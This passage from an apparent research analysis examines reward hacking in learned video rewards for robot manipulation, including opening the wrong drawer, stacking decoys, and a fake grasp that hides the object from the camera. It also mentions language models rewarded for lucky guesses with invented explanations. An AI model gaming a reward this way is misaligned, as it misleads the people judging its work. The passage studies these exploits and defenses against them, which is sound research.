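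The re-rendering repair needed no human labels. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, much like training on the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, it eliminated the decoy stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, 10.8% of attempts opened the wrong drawer.

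Rendering the images again without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from moving them back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, failed badly. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes on the drawer task, the arm had also moved another drawer more than 1 mm. After training on this rule, it succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

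The repair assumes that the user doesn't care about unnamed objects. In RAPL's clutter task, an instruction to push the rectangular blocks to the goal wouldn't mention the cubes, but the user wants them left alone. If the software put the cubes back before computing the reward, the reward wouldn't penalize the robot for moving them. The repair also needs a simulator or another way to edit the objects in the video convincingly.

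### What a policy could exploit in a frozen encoder

Luo and colleagues also used the restricted policy to test a reward computed from frozen embeddings. The reward was the similarity between an attempt's last image and the instruction, both embedded by LIV, a model for images and text. In stacking with a blue decoy, wrong-object stacks rose in all four runs, and successes fell from between 15 and 24 of 64 attempts to between 2 and 6. With the nearly red decoy, the same four runs showed no clear increase, and neither did six runs on the drawer task.

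A policy can therefore exploit a frozen embedding in some settings. LIV compares an image with a sentence, whereas RAPL first tunes its encoder on rankings and then compares a video with an expert's video, so we can only infer how the results apply to RAPL.

With a distance reward, weak optimization makes a behavior more common if its transport cost is below the average for the attempts it can replace. Suppose the expert moves the gripper and an object from 0 to 1, and we compare only the final frames. The encoder gives full weight to the object's position and a weight of *a* to the gripper's position, which is a distractor.

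| Attempt | Share at the start | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 80% | 1 + a |
| Moves the gripper without the object | 10% | 1 |
| Succeeds | 10% | 0 |

The average cost is 0.9 + 0.8a. If a is above 1/8, moving the empty gripper has a lower cost than average, so weak optimization makes it more common. Yet success has the lowest cost for any value of a, so this reward would pass a test of whether it distinguishes successes from failures.

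With a = 1 and β = 1, the share of empty movements rises from 10% to 15%, while successes rise to 41%. Lowering β to 1/3 raises successes to 93% and cuts empty movements to 5%. More optimization eventually corrects this particular error because success still scores best. If the task were so hard that the robot never succeeded by chance, the policy would probably converge to moving the empty gripper.

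An encoder that ignores too much causes a different problem. If it registered the gripper but not the object, a successful attempt and the same gripper movement without the object would earn the same reward. Under the formula, both would stay equally common however strong the optimization. In practice, the policy would probably drift toward whichever is easier, which is usually leaving the object behind.

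*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in systems that score only a language model's final answer. A careful derivation and a lucky guess with an invented explanation get the same reward if they reach the same answer.

RAPL's last layer turns 512 features into 32 numbers, so the features can change in at least 480 independent directions without affecting the embedding. Many of those changes are probably irrelevant to the user or impossible for the robot to produce. But if no ranked video showed the robot crushing the chips while it held the bag by its edges, the embedding may not reflect crushing, and a policy could learn to grip the edges far too hard.

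The fake grasp could also fool RAPL. If the expert's hand covers the object in the final frames, a hand held in front of the object may produce nearly the same image. A person ranking videos from that camera may rank the fake as highly as a real grasp.

### How much RAPL's own results show

RAPL's encoder stayed frozen while the policies trained, so the policies could have learned to exploit its errors. Tian and colleagues evaluated the policies with the ground-truth reward, and in all four simulated tasks they succeeded about as often as policies trained on that reward. This is some evidence that RAPL's reward is robust, because a serious exploit would probably have lowered the success rate.

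However, all four tasks involve pushing objects to a goal, and an overall success rate can hide a growing problem. In the drawer experiment, the main Robometer runs raised success by only 3.7 points less than runs using the simulator's measurement did, but they also made the arm open the wrong drawer much more often. RAPL's policy failed in about 30% of attempts at the pushing task, and the success rate doesn't show whether the arm stalled in those attempts or pushed the objects separately, which its owner disliked.

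Luo and colleagues' check would be easy to apply here by sorting the initial policy's failures by type and comparing their average transport costs. In the hardware study, this would add little work because people already had to watch videos of the initial policy to rank them.

### Defenses during training

A distance reward offers some protection against exploitation because it keeps the policy near the expert videos. A learned score can keep rising as an arm spins faster, but a transport cost can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only if the robot matches the expert in every feature the encoder captures. This doesn't protect against differences the encoder doesn't capture. Having ten expert videos also weakens the protection slightly, because the reward uses the closest one, so the robot needs to imitate only the video that is easiest to fake.

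Another defense is to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives theoretical support for restricting the set of possible policies. It proves that reward hacking is essentially unavoidable when the set is large, but a finite set can be safe under certain conditions.

But Luo and colleagues found that gentler optimization only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point during the five runs with the second initial policy:

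| Training rounds | KL divergence per decision | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 points | +0.7 points |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 points | +2.0 points |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 points | +2.7 points |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |

Stopping after ten rounds would have prevented most of the harm, but also most of the benefit. When the reward was Robometer's score multiplied by a success classifier's output, the policy moved slightly further, to 2.38, but success rose by 15.5 points and wrong-drawer failures didn't increase. So the direction the reward pushes the policy matters more than the distance. However, the classifier had learned from 384 attempts labeled by the simulator, and a user's preferences don't come with such labels.

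In RAPL's hardware study, direct preference optimization limited drift from the initial policy. It also used comparisons between motions sampled from that policy, so training didn't repeatedly search for new images that the encoder would misjudge. This is probably safer than reinforcement learning against the same reward, though the policy still learns from the encoder's mistakes in the synthetic rankings.

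People can also keep judging videos while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues did this in their experiments, and asked for comparisons about half as often once training had lasted twice as long.

Answers collected later in training can be far more informative about an exploit. If one attempt in 1,000 is a fake grasp, only 0.3% of random three-video sets contain one. Once training has made half the attempts fake, three in four sets contain both a fake and a genuine attempt, so the encoder can learn the difference from a ranking. However, Tien and colleagues found that new comparisons are not always enough.

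Tian and colleagues trained the encoder once and left updates to the reward during policy training for future work. To update RAPL's reward, researchers could ask people to rank the highest-scoring new attempts alongside an expert video, since those attempts are likely to include any that exploit the reward. The policy would then have to adapt to a new reward after each encoder update.

People would also need to see what the robot is really doing. If they ranked the fake grasp from the original camera angle, each new answer could reinforce the mistake, but a side view would expose it.
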